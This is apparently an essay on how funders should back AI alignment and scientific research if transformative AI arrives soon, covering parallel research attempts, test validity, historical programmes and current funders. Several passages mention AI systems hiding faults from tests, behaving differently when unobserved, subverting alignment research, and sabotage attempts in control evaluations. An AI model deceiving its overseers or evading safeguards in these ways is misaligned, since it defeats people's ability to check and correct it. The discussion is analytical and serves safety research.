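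AI could weaken this argument by making some experiments unnecessary. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, can already predict many proteins' shapes well enough that scientists don't need to spend months working them out in a laboratory. But AlphaFold learned from the results of earlier laboratory work, which scientists had been adding to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971.

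AI systems might also run many experiments at once with robots, or design a better study than the one people began in 2027. A better design is the more serious risk for a funder, because five years of the wrong measurements would give little head start. Scientists can reduce this risk by keeping raw data and samples, so that later researchers can use them to study new questions. Overall, the objection holds for analysis and theory in these fields but mostly fails for measurements that take years.

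### Alignment

The objection is hardest to judge for alignment, because people need part of the solution before they can safely leave the rest to AI. If they don't know whether an AI system will do what they intend, they can't be sure that its alignment research is honest and sound. A system with its own aims might produce a method that seems to work but leaves those aims in place.

People can rely on Alpöge's proof without trusting Claude. The checkers worked on a plain export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't have affected them. Epoch grades its Erdős problems with a checker that Lean's developers designed to withstand attempts to cheat. Mathematicians also agreed in advance on exactly what the Riemann hypothesis says. Nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for a powerful AI system to be safe, so a machine can't verify a proof that such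 a system is safe.

Some parts of alignment are easier to specify. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested automated alignment researchers, AI systems meant to do alignment research, on ten target failures and compared them with 28 human researchers. A list of specific failures gives an AI system a definite task and lets people compare methods on the same problem. If AI systems can fix known failures cheaply, a funder has little reason to pay people to do it by hand for years.

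But even a decisive win for AI in such a contest would be weak evidence about failures that aren't on the list. The people who choose the targets have already done some of the research by noticing a problem and deciding how to recognise progress on it. The worst failures might appear only in more capable systems, or only when a system believes nobody is testing it. A sample of 28 people is also fairly small, given how much researchers in the field vary in skill and experience.

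The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts shows how a mistake can spread when later work builds on earlier work. OpenAI could withdraw all three papers the next day. But if an AI company trained its next model with a faulty alignment method, and that model then helped design the methods for its successor, the company might not be able to undo the mistake.

Supporters of automated alignment research can reply that the first AI systems that can help could be too weak to be very dangerous. People could use these systems to develop better checks, use those checks to supervise slightly more capable systems, and so on. This is a reasonable plan, and much alignment work may eventually happen this way. But it requires a period when AI is good enough to do the research and people can still correct it. If an intelligence explosion shortens that period to a few months, people will have little time to develop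 the first checks while also using them.

So the objection holds for alignment experiments with a clear measure of success, but not for deciding what to measure and how to tell whether the results can be trusted. A foundation could sensibly save some money to buy AI labour for those experiments, as long as it pays people to work on those decisions now. If it saves all its money, it may end up with many AI-written alignment papers and no good way to tell which are right.

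### Work that keeps its value either way

Some of the best uses of money don't depend on whether AI or people do the rest of the research. One example is Lean, which developers at Microsoft created in the early 2010s to check that software would work as intended, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Mathematicians adopted it later, and it would have been useful even if AI had never learned any mathematics. Because Lean, Mathlib and people who knew how to use them already existed, 17 million lines of AI-assisted proof took about a day to verify. Similarly, Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems, which he began in 2023, became a way to measure AI because the questions were already written down.

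Fields other than mathematics would also benefit from better ways of checking results, such as shared tests, independent replication and records of what an AI system did during a project. None of these would be as conclusive as checking a proof in Lean. They would help catch human errors even if AI progress stalled, and would become much more valuable if AI began to produce research faster than anyone could read it.

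Good datasets and instruments are also useful to both today's scientists and future AI systems. A faster microscope helps a biologist now and would help an AI system later, since the AI would still need measurements of real cells. A dataset keeps its value best when it is public, well documented and expensive to collect again. It is a worse investment if AI could reproduce it in a week, or if scientists processed it for a single narrow question.

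The case for funding training is more doubtful. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until 2032, and by then AI may do much of what the doctorate taught. But Alpöge needed to know enough mathematics to point Claude in a useful direction, and it takes people like Buzzard and Sutherland to judge whether a result matters. Sutherland told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that mathematicians have years of work ahead to dig into the proof and learn how to apply it. A funder who expects a near transition should probably help experienced researchers move into checking and directing AI research, since they could be useful within months, and be more cautious about training that takes five years.

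## When many parallel attempts beat a few

The fifth premise of the argument for urgent funding is that nobody knows which approach will work, so many attempts beat a few. The reasoning behind it fits in a short formula. If a funder backs n attempts at a problem, each attempt has probability p of success, and no attempt's result affects another's, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

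The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. If p is 5 percent, ten attempts have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one success, and twenty have a 64 percent chance. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the others fail. The tenth adds about three percentage points and the twentieth about two.

How many attempts to fund depends on what a solution is worth. If it is worth 100 times the cost of one attempt, and p is 5 percent, the funder should fund 32 attempts. If it is worth 1,000 times the cost, the number is 77. Harder problems call for more attempts, up to a point. When a solution is worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, the best number is 24 if p is 20 percent and 230 if p is 1 percent, but if p is below 0.1 percent, no attempt is worth its cost. The economist F. M. Scherer (2011), using more detailed models in *Parallel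 R&D Paths Revisited*, likewise found that it pays to back more approaches when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to succeed.

Ignorance alone still doesn't establish the premise. Ten attempts that each have a 5 percent chance of success are a worse choice than one project that has a 50 percent chance and costs as much as all ten. The formula also leaves out several things a funder has to consider, including whether the attempts are likely to fail for the same reason.

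### Attempts that fail together

Twenty research teams may share a method, data or an understanding of the problem. If that shared understanding is wrong, all twenty fail, which is called correlated failure.

Suppose a family of approaches has a 50 percent chance of being hopeless, and otherwise each attempt in it has a 10 percent chance of success. Each attempt still has a 5 percent chance overall, but twenty attempts in this family have only a 44 percent chance of at least one success, down from 64. The table shows how this chance changes if the funder spreads the twenty attempts over several independent families of this kind.

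| Families | Attempts in each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 44% |
| 2 | 10 | 55% |
| 4 | 5 | 60% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |

No number of attempts in a single family can raise the chance of success above 50 percent, and forty attempts already reach 49 percent. Eighteen attempts split between two families have a 52 percent chance. With only two attempts, it hardly matters whether they are in the same family, but once a family has ten or twenty, spreading attempts across families matters much more than adding more.

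The second family can be less promising than the first and still be worth funding. Even if it has a 75 percent chance of being hopeless, moving six of the twenty attempts into it raises the overall chance of success slightly, from 44 to 46 percent. This is because the twentieth attempt in the first family adds less than one percentage point, about half as much as a first attempt in the second would. A reviewer who scores each proposal on its own merits would choose all twenty from the first family and miss this gain.

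Many AI alignment methods train a system on people's judgments of its behaviour, so they all assume that people can tell good behaviour from bad. If an AI system's work becomes too complicated for anyone to judge, these methods could all fail at once, however many teams have refined them. Methods that examine what happens inside the network have their own weaknesses, but don't depend on that assumption in the same way. McCaleb's complaint that commercial money goes overwhelmingly into scaling transformers is also about the risk that many attempts could fail for the same reason.

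Many organisations working on a problem won't necessarily try different approaches. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to argue that some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but that competing firms may duplicate each other's work too much. Scherer points out that a single organisation running many trials may also duplicate work if it favours certain broad technical approaches.

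### Attempts too small to work

A funder with a fixed budget can afford more attempts only by making each one smaller. Suppose $20 million pays for ten teams, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. The same money could pay for twenty teams at $1 million each. If halving a team's budget halves its chance of success, the overall chance stays at about 40 percent. If each smaller team still has a 4 percent chance, the overall chance rises to 56 percent. But if each team's chance falls to 1 percent, because it can't afford an essential instrument or specialist, the overall chance falls to 18 percent.

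Mathematics often suits small attempts, since one person with a computer can try to prove a theorem. Tsao's team at Astera plans to record large numbers of brain cells while writing patterns into the brain. That work needs surgeons, engineers and expensive equipment in one place. Ten teams with a tenth of the equipment each might learn nothing useful.

Sometimes a funder can pay for many cheap first steps and only a few full projects. Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, recommended parallel projects mainly for the early, cheaper stages of development. He thought the case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. In 1934, according to Scherer, the chemical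 company DuPont similarly made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon and took only five into further experiments.

Funding many cheap tests and then developing the best candidates works only if the tests predict how the full projects will go. An alignment method that works on a small language model may fail on a much more capable one. If so, a funder who tests a hundred methods on small models learns little about which to develop.

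### One after another or all at once

Attempts can also be made one after another, so that a success saves the cost of the remaining attempts. Scherer retells and extends a well-known example of parallel development that Richard Nelson gave in 1961. In it, the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it reveals a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The table gives the average result for several strategies.

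| Strategy | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three prototypes at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three prototypes in sequence | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost $1 million, which makes building three at once the best of the parallel strategies. Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the sequential strategy in the last row, where the Air Force builds another prototype only if the previous one was poor. That strategy is the cheapest but also the slowest. If the Air Force builds three at once instead, each month saved costs a little over half a million dollars.

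A deadline makes the difference much larger. If the aircraft must be ready within 50 months to be of any use, building prototypes one at a time has only a 40 percent chance of success, because the first one has to be good. Building three at once raises the chance to 78 percent. The example is still easier than most research, since even a poor design eventually becomes a working aircraft.

When every attempt can fail, running them all at once can be very wasteful. Scherer worked out the cheapest schedule for a funder who has six periods and wants a 95 percent chance of success from attempts that each have a 5 percent chance. It starts with 6 attempts and, as long as all of them fail, continues with 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. The funder pays for 60 attempts in the worst case but only about 23 on average, because the funding stops at the first success. A funder with time for just one round pays for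 all 60. With two rounds, of 20 and then 40, the average is about 34.

Most of the saving therefore comes from having a second round, and Scherer's more general calculations show the same pattern. In one case, each trial takes a year and has a 1 percent chance of success. Spreading the trials over two years is substantially more profitable than running them all in the first, while a third or fourth year adds little. If each attempt at a problem takes three years, a funder can still make most of the saving when the window stays open for six years, but a second round would finish too late if the window closes in four.

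These figures leave out learning, which can make running attempts in sequence even better. In the earlier example of a family with a 50 percent chance of being hopeless, ten failures in a row raise that chance to about 74 percent. The next attempt then has only a 2.6 percent chance of success, so the funder should move to a new family, where the chance is still 5 percent. A funder who has already paid for all twenty attempts can't do this. But parallel teams can also learn from each other as they work, though only if they share their failures promptly. Scherer thinks this learning strengthens the case for running them together.

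A funder who doesn't know the deadline could run more early attempts than Scherer's schedule includes, because the schedule's first round of six has only a 26 percent chance of producing a success before the other attempts can start.

### Recognising a success

Scherer repeats the story that Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. Edison could see whether a filament glowed and how long it lasted, so good ones were easy to recognise. Drug companies find it much harder to recognise a good drug, because a molecule that works in a dish or a mouse often fails in patients.

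*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tries to explain why drug research became so expensive while its tools improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and from the mid-1990s the cost of testing molecules against a target fell about tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

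In Scannell and Bosley's model, every candidate drug has a score on some test and a true score for how well it would do in patients. They call the correlation between the two the test's predictive validity. A correlation of 0 means the test is useless, and 1 means it is perfect. They found that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1, say from 0.4 to 0.5, often helps more than testing ten times as many candidates. When the correlation is very low, even testing thousands of times as many candidates hardly helps.

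In one example, a tenth of the candidates are good, and a company keeps only those that score in the top tenth on each of four tests. If the tests correlate at 0.9 with the true outcome and with each other, the company has to test 22 candidates for each good one, and 9 percent of its final choices are bad. If the correlations are 0.3, it has to test about 739 candidates for each good one, and 52 percent of its final choices are bad.

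Scannell and Bosley's explanation for the rising cost is a hypothesis. They suggest that the best tests led to good treatments, after which researchers had less reason to use them, and the diseases that remained were those with worse tests. Nobody measures most of the correlations in the model directly, so the idea is hard to check. Their point about testing depends less on the history of the drug industry, since it follows from how any test works:

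odds that a candidate is good after a test = odds before the test × (share of good candidates that pass ÷ share of bad candidates that pass)

Testing more methods doesn't change the share of passing methods that work. Suppose each alignment method has a 5 percent chance of working, and a test passes 90 percent of the methods that work and 10 percent of those that don't. Only about a third of the methods that pass will work, whether twenty or two hundred are tested. If the test passed only 1 percent of the methods that don't work, about five in six of those that pass would work.

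Suppose an AI company picks one of the methods that pass and relies on it. With twenty methods and the weaker test, it has about a 31 percent chance of choosing a method that works and a 65 percent chance of choosing one that doesn't. With the second funder's ten methods and stronger test, the chance of choosing a working method rises slightly to 35 percent, and the chance of choosing a bad one falls to 7 percent. If a bad method could lead to a catastrophe, the better test is worth far more than the ten extra methods.

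Alignment researchers also have a harder time checking their tests than drug companies do. A drug company eventually learns from a clinical trial how well its earlier tests predicted the result. The equivalent for alignment would be to see how a very capable AI system behaves when it could do serious harm, but people want to avoid that experiment. Without its result, nobody can be sure how well any earlier test predicts that behavior.

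Researchers can partly check how well methods work by training a model to have a known fault and seeing which methods find or remove it. They then know the right answer, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises on its own. Agreement between several tests can mislead if the tests are too similar. In Scannell and Bosley's model, adding a second test that closely resembles the first but has little to do with the true outcome can make the final choices worse. If every alignment test uses the same few small models, a method may pass them all and still fail on a more powerful system.

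In the drug model, running more candidates through a poor test mostly wastes money. With AI it might do harm, because a method could pass the test by teaching a system to hide a fault, and a wider search is more likely to find such a method. Scannell and Bosley recommend making tests more valid before using them on more candidates, which seems even better advice for alignment than for drugs.

### The atomic bomb and the Covid vaccines

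The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War is probably the most famous case of parallel research. The government initially backed five ways of producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. According to Scherer, it expected in May 1942 that each would cost about $100 million, and it took four into production.

Picking a winner early would have been hard, since the ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge looked like the best ways to enrich uranium. The centrifuge proved too difficult, and the government cancelled its production plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion worked and, combined with electromagnetic separation, produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. Poorer countries later came to prefer centrifuges, so the idea was sound but could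 not be developed by the deadline.

The project differed from most open-ended research in ways that helped parallel work. Physicists could list a few methods that relied on very different engineering, so one could fail without the others failing too. They could measure how much material each method produced. The government could also afford to build every plant at full size, so backing several methods didn't leave them all underfunded.

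The same applies to Operation Warp Speed, the programme through which the US government backed Covid vaccines in 2020. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations beyond Covid Vaccines?*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, lists "multiple shots on goal" among the programme's main features. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientist, told the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020) that his team decided on the first day to use four vaccine technologies, with two vaccines for each. He wanted to hedge against failure, delay and poor execution. The programme advanced six candidates. According to GAO (2021), the audit office of the US Congress, five had entered the last stage of trials by 30 January 2021. Regulators had already authorised two of these, Moderna's and Pfizer's, for emergency use.

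D'Souza and colleagues put the usual chance of success for a vaccine candidate at 7 percent and count four successes among the six. If each of the six had an independent 7 percent chance, the chance of any success would have been only 35 percent, and the chance of four or more about 1 in 3,000. The candidates were clearly much more likely to succeed than usual. One reason is that the programme chose only candidates with good early data. In his Senate testimony, *Statement by General Gustave F. Perna* (2021), the programme's chief operating officer also mentions better vaccine technology and knowledge of a similar earlier virus. The coronavirus may also have been easy to vaccinate against, which would have helped all six.

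The candidates also shared a weakness, because all six trained the immune system to recognise the same protein on the virus's surface. Using different technologies protected against problems such as one technology being hard to manufacture, but if targeting that protein had given no protection, all six would probably have failed.

Success was again much easier to recognise than it is in alignment. The programme's trials had 30,000 to 50,000 participants each, and researchers could count how many people in each group fell ill. Perna says the companies agreed to measure the same outcomes and share data. The companies also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. This would have wasted money on any that failed, but it saved months on those that succeeded.

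The programme's widely cited cost was $18 billion, while Perna gives more than $31 billion in contracts for vaccines and treatments together. D'Souza and colleagues put the pandemic harm avoided at $26 billion a day, so at either figure the programme could pay for itself by bringing vaccines forward by less than two days. Few problems benefit as much from being solved sooner. It isn't clear how much of the success came from public research money. Slaoui told BioCentury that Pfizer carried all the financial risk of its own vaccine and that the programme mainly gave it a financial incentive and practical help.

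D'Souza and colleagues would use the model only for urgent problems of national importance that need unusual coordination, have a well-defined technical goal and offer companies too little profit. They think it suits removing carbon dioxide from the air better than treating Alzheimer's disease, where companies already have strong incentives and speed is valuable but not "now or never". Alignment would be urgent enough if the transition is near, but it still lacks a well-defined goal.

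### Research without a fixed target

The bomb and vaccine projects needed at least one success, and further successes added less. Open-ended research may produce several useful results, and one may be worth far more than the rest. Scherer cites evidence that the most profitable tenth of innovations earn 48 to 93 percent of the profits in a sample.

He studied this with a simulated dartboard of 100 squares, most worth little and a few worth a great deal. Each dart landed at random, and hitting the same square twice added nothing. The average prize was about $7,000. When darts cost $4,000 or less, it paid to throw at least 100 of them, even though many landed on squares that had already been hit. Similarly, a funder of basic research who can't tell a great idea from a mediocre one should back many ideas if each is cheap.

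The results also show that luck can make a losing strategy look profitable. When darts cost $8,000 each, more than the average prize, the simulation still made a profit of about $80,000 on 20 throws, averaged over 40 boards. Paying more per dart than the average square is worth should lose money on average, so this profit came from luck, as Scherer largely acknowledges. Similarly, a foundation that has made twenty grants, including one great success, knows very little about whether its selection method works.

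### Funding that tolerates failure

Funders get a wide variety of approaches only if researchers are willing to try unusual ones. In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to support three projects. Its reviewers advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it would almost certainly fail. He put most of the money into it anyway, and it won him a share of the Nobel Prize in 2007. Capecchi later said that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't produced strong results in time.

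Many scientists would have taken the reviewers' advice, with good reason. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, found that the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, by four measures of risk. The penalty was larger for new investigators. If everyone responds by choosing a safe project, a funder can pay for hundreds of attempts and still get only a few kinds of approach.

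Capecchi's story comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), a study of an alternative to NIH funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, chooses people rather than projects, supports them for five years at a time, lets them change direction and makes their first review lenient. The study compared 73 HHMI investigators with several hundred NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, and adjusted for differences in their earlier records.

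HHMI support led a scientist to publish an estimated 39 percent more papers, and 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. HHMI investigators also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. This would be expected if they were taking bigger risks, but is harder to explain if HHMI simply picks the best scientists.

But HHMI didn't choose its investigators at random, and statistical adjustments may not fully correct for this. According to the science blog Nintil, the investigators already had more than twice as many papers in the top 1 percent as the comparison group before their appointments. In the raw figures, their lead grew afterwards, but by much less than 96 percent. Azoulay and colleagues also note that HHMI investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, and doubt how well the programme would work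 on a larger scale. The study is decent evidence that tolerance for failure encourages bolder research among elite scientists, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Longer grants alone may do less to encourage risky work. Myers and Tham (2023, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*) asked academic researchers how they would use hypothetical grants of different lengths and sizes. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and Nature reported that even this change was not substantial. Tenured professors have permanent jobs that they are unlikely to lose over a failed project. A funder who wants risky work from younger researchers may also have to offer them some job security, or at least fund their search for the next job.

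The delay before benefits appear is a problem for anyone who expects a sharp transition soon. HHMI investigators began to pull ahead of the comparison group only four to five years after their appointments, so a foundation that started a similar programme in January 2027 might see the first benefits in 2031 or 2032.

Funders could shorten the wait by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. Nintil describes a model in which this produces the most breakthroughs, but objects that scientists choose projects with the funder in mind. If they expect to lose their funding at the first disappointing review, they won't propose anything that takes long to look promising. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* suggests a string of shorter grants with milestones, on the grounds that even very long projects produce something to assess along the way. The Apollo programme, for example,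 was demonstrating rockets within about two years. To leave room for unusual approaches, reviewers would have to accept a well-run experiment as a milestone even if it failed.

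## How funders have acted on short deadlines

In 2020 McCaleb paid for 15 grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which assesses applications and helps donors decide where to give. The grants totaled $500,000, an average of about $33,000 each. In February 2026 McCaleb committed more than $1 billion to a single research effort at Astera. Those who argue for urgent funding recommend supporting many different attempts that can finish soon, and each of the large funders has followed only part of that advice.

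### Astera's large programmes

Astera will spend the $1 billion over ten years on AI systems modelled on the brain. Dileep George leads the work. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who also came from Google DeepMind, will lead research on world models, which are systems that learn how their surroundings behave and use that knowledge to plan. Doris Tsao's neuroscience programme will supply ideas about how the brain solves such problems, and her team should get ideas for new experiments from the difficulties the engineers run into. The third large programme is Radial, the life sciences division.

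Each division runs semi-independently under a leader with what McCaleb and Chou call "CEO-like authority", while the foundation provides money and administration. This helps with a short deadline, because George can presumably hire a researcher or drop an experiment without waiting months for a grant committee. But it also makes each division depend on one person's technical judgment. If George is wrong about what AI engineers can learn from brains, extra teams under him will probably be wrong in the same way.

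Astera is therefore making a few large attempts. McCaleb could reply that the rest of the field already makes a huge number of attempts to scale transformers, so one serious effort on a neglected approach adds more variety than another small effort on the popular one. That is a good reply if the neglected approaches have a reasonable chance of working. Large attempts also suit this research because connecting brain recordings to new AI systems needs a large team and couldn't be done for $33,000.

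McCaleb and Chou also did some of their searching first, spending five years trying different directions before narrowing Astera to two areas. This approach makes sense if the early attempts showed which areas were promising, but McCaleb and Chou don't describe any such results. They say they chose the two areas partly because they know them well. Astera's residency programme still supports early-stage projects outside the mainstream, though they are refocusing it on subjects where Astera has its own experts.

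Astera's spending rate suits a distant deadline better than a near one. Its three ten-year commitments come to roughly $200 million a year, about 5 percent of Forbes's estimate of McCaleb's fortune. The recommended rate in Cook and Corlouer's model was at least that high even for a funder who expected AGI around 2050, and at least five times as high for one who expected it around 2030. The comparison is rough, because their model covers only AI safety and the 5 percent is a share of a personal fortune rather than a research budget.

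If Astera paid out the $1 billion in ten equal yearly instalments, starting now, and the window for useful work had a 30 percent chance of closing each year, on average about $320 million would go out while it was open. With a 5 percent yearly chance, the average would be about $800 million.

### How the S-process turns judgments into grants

SFF divides its donors' money by a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". It has five steps:

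1. An organisation applies. A "speculator", a trusted person with a budget for quick grants, can approve some money at once. Survival and Flourishing Fund says that most recipients get it within a month of approval. This early grant also guarantees the application a place in the full round.
2. Each assessor draws a curve for each application that shows how much good the first dollar would do, how quickly the value of further dollars falls, and when more money would stop helping. Assessors discuss the applications and revise their curves.
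3. The donor draws similar curves for the assessors, which show how much he wants to defer to each of them.
4. Software uses both sets of curves to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and calculates a recommended amount for each applicant.
5. The donor makes final adjustments. He can also fund projects that the process did not recommend.

The method favours projects that at least one assessor is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. In a simplified case, two assessors have enough money to fund two of three projects, A, B and C. The first scores them 10, 6 and 6, and the second scores them 0, 6 and 6. A committee that averaged the scores would fund B and C, because A averages only 5. If each assessor directs half the money instead, the first funds A and the second funds B or C. This gives unusual approaches a better chance, which a funder needs to avoid backing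 twenty similar attempts.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows the effect. That year SFF added a simulated assessor whose curves were the average of everyone else's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, was due to receive about $1.61 million, of which $1.56 million came from three assessors, including Mowshowitz, and none from the simulated assessor. Most of the $919,000 for FAR AI, another safety organisation, came from the simulated assessor. The $667,000 recommendation for a company called Ovelle Bio stayed on the list even though at least two assessors publicly disowned it.

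Relying on individual enthusiasm can also give a few people a lot of influence. SFF expected the panel of three assessors behind most of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's grant to recommend $2 million to $4 million in total. They recommended $14 million, or about 41 percent of the round. If all three share a blind spot, it affects a large part of the money. The donor can reduce this risk by choosing assessors who disagree, but he has to know enough about the field to recognise real disagreement.

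### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million from its 2026 main round, far more than its earlier estimate of $14 million to $28 million, partly because a second donor took part. The original donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, accounts for about $34 million, and the second, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, for about $29 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has published a list of 115 grants, with a median of about $330,000. The largest, of up to $3.7 million, is for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. The ten largest make up about 35 percent of the total, and 22 grants are below $100,000. Astera's brain-inspired AI effort would cost an average of $100 million a year, more than all 115 grants together.

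The 115 grants have many different goals. They support AI safety research, journalism, longevity research, DNA security, campaigns to pause AI and a conference on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics. A donor with broad aims may be right to fund all of these, but only some of them are attempts to solve alignment.

SFF is also not especially fast. Applications for the main round closed on 22 April. The fund planned to announce its recommendations in September and pay grants by the end of the year, so an applicant could wait eight months. Quick grants from speculators make up for some of this delay. In 2025, about $6.7 million, nearly a fifth of the round's total, had already gone out when the fund announced its recommendations.

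Matching pledges can delay funding, because SFF's donor pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. About $9 million of the 2026 total comes as matching pledges. METR, for instance, can receive about $2.2 million, of which $1.4 million is a matching pledge. The pledges should make organisations less dependent on one donor and may bring new money into the field. A funder with a very near deadline might still prefer to pay the whole grant at once so that staff can do research instead of fundraising.

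The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) spending has risen and fallen as forecasts have shortened. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds totaling about $5 million in 2020, $42 million in 2023, $24 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, before this year's jump. The number of donors and how much each wants to give may explain these changes as well as views about AI timelines do.

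Tallinn is also helping to fund a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier AI laboratories. Before a laboratory deploys a new system, staff from another laboratory would help check its security under independent supervision. A prize lets a funder encourage many attempts while paying only for success. It should be fairly easy to tell whether an inspection has taken place, whereas a prize for solving alignment would be much harder to judge.

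### Coefficient Giving's change of method

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is much larger. In its call for technical AI safety research (Open Philanthropy, 2025), it described 21 areas it wanted to fund, identifying its favourites and the topics that would face a higher bar. Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists the budget as roughly $40 million, with more available if the applications were good enough. Divided equally, that would be about $1.9 million per area.

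Several of the favourites involve checking whether a safety method works. In a control evaluation, for example, one team designs safeguards against an AI system that may be trying to sabotage its developers, and another team directs the AI and tries to get past them. Research on backdoors, another favourite, tests methods against planted faults that appear only on certain inputs.

Listing many areas is a reasonable way to get variety, because the funder is less likely to receive many versions of one fashionable idea. But the areas are not fully independent, since many of the favourites involve experiments on large language models. If the most dangerous systems turn out to work very differently, as McCaleb and George's views about transformers suggest they might, much of this work could lose value at once.

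Coefficient Giving has since become more explicit about the deadline. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work writes that transformative AI "may arrive soon, and the world isn't ready for it". In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It says it now gives substantially more and decides faster. It has also launched Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious new safety initiatives.

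According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expects to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. Its staff found that many important gaps attracted no good applications. As their timelines shortened, they put more effort into deciding what the field needed and recruiting people to do it. This takes far more staff time per dollar, so they closed a call for proposals to free up time.

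A shorter deadline has therefore pushed Coefficient Giving toward deciding for itself what should be tried. This can save time, since a funder that knows a particular organisation is missing doesn't have to wait for someone to propose it. But a funder can recruit only for gaps it has noticed, and an open call can bring in ideas that nobody on its staff would have had. Closing the call loses those ideas, which matters when nobody knows which approach will work. Coefficient Giving's staff say they would rather have enough people to do both.

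Splitting $1 billion a year into grants the size of SFF's median would mean about 3,000 grants. If each took one grantmaker a week to find and assess, Coefficient Giving would need more than 60 people working on this full-time. Larger grants reduce the work, which is one reason a funder in a hurry may make fewer attempts than it would like.

### The Alignment Project and the OpenAI Foundation

AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, probably comes closest to funding many attempts at one hard problem. The concern behind it is that today's methods may fail on more capable systems, which doesn't depend on a particular date. Its first 60 awards could support a wide variety of approaches, but we can't tell from the number alone how many of the projects would fail for the same reason.

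The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion, roughly a tenth of what it is worth, but has not said over how many years it will spend the money. Over ten years, that would be $2.5 billion a year, far more than any other funder described here spends. Over fifty, it would be $500 million a year. The foundation also plans to spend some of the money on life sciences and community programmes rather than AI safety, and it may be easier to spend large sums quickly in those areas. For people who expect a transition within a few years, the amount the foundation will spend on alignment next year therefore matters much more than the $25 billion total.

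The table compares the five funders. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Funder | Size and number of grants | Time to a decision | Variety | View of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astera | About $2 billion over ten years, mostly in three programmes | Division leaders make technical decisions | Two broad areas | An "event horizon", with no date |
| SFF, 2026 main round | $63.64 million in 115 grants | Six to eight months, or less for a quick grant | Very wide, including work outside AI | No date |
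| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion expected for AI in 2026 | Faster than before, by its own account | 21 technical areas in the 2025 call | Transformative AI "may arrive soon" |
| Alignment Project | 60 awards in the first round | – | Many projects on one problem | Today's methods may fail on stronger AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, with no timetable | – | Includes life sciences and community programmes | – |

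### Concentrated, cautious and slow

The people who urge donors to give early complain that AI safety depends on too few funders, mainly Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. They say good projects often wait three to six months for a decision. They also think the large funders prefer well-known organisations and avoid work that could damage their reputations, such as building a public movement.

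How much a funder loses by waiting depends on how soon the window is likely to close. If it has a 30 percent chance of closing each year, there is a 16 percent chance that it closes during a six-month review. The review is then worthwhile only if it makes the average grant about 20 percent better. If the yearly risk is 5 percent, an improvement of less than 3 percent is enough. A slow review could easily improve grants by 3 percent, but the last few months of paperwork are unlikely to improve them by 20 percent.

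At least one funder is spending slowly. The Future of Life Institute reportedly holds several hundred million dollars and paid out about $30 million in 2025. If it holds $300 million, it paid out a tenth of its money that year. That is a higher rate than Cook and Corlouer thought the field was spending at in 2022, but well below the rate they recommended if AGI arrives around 2030.

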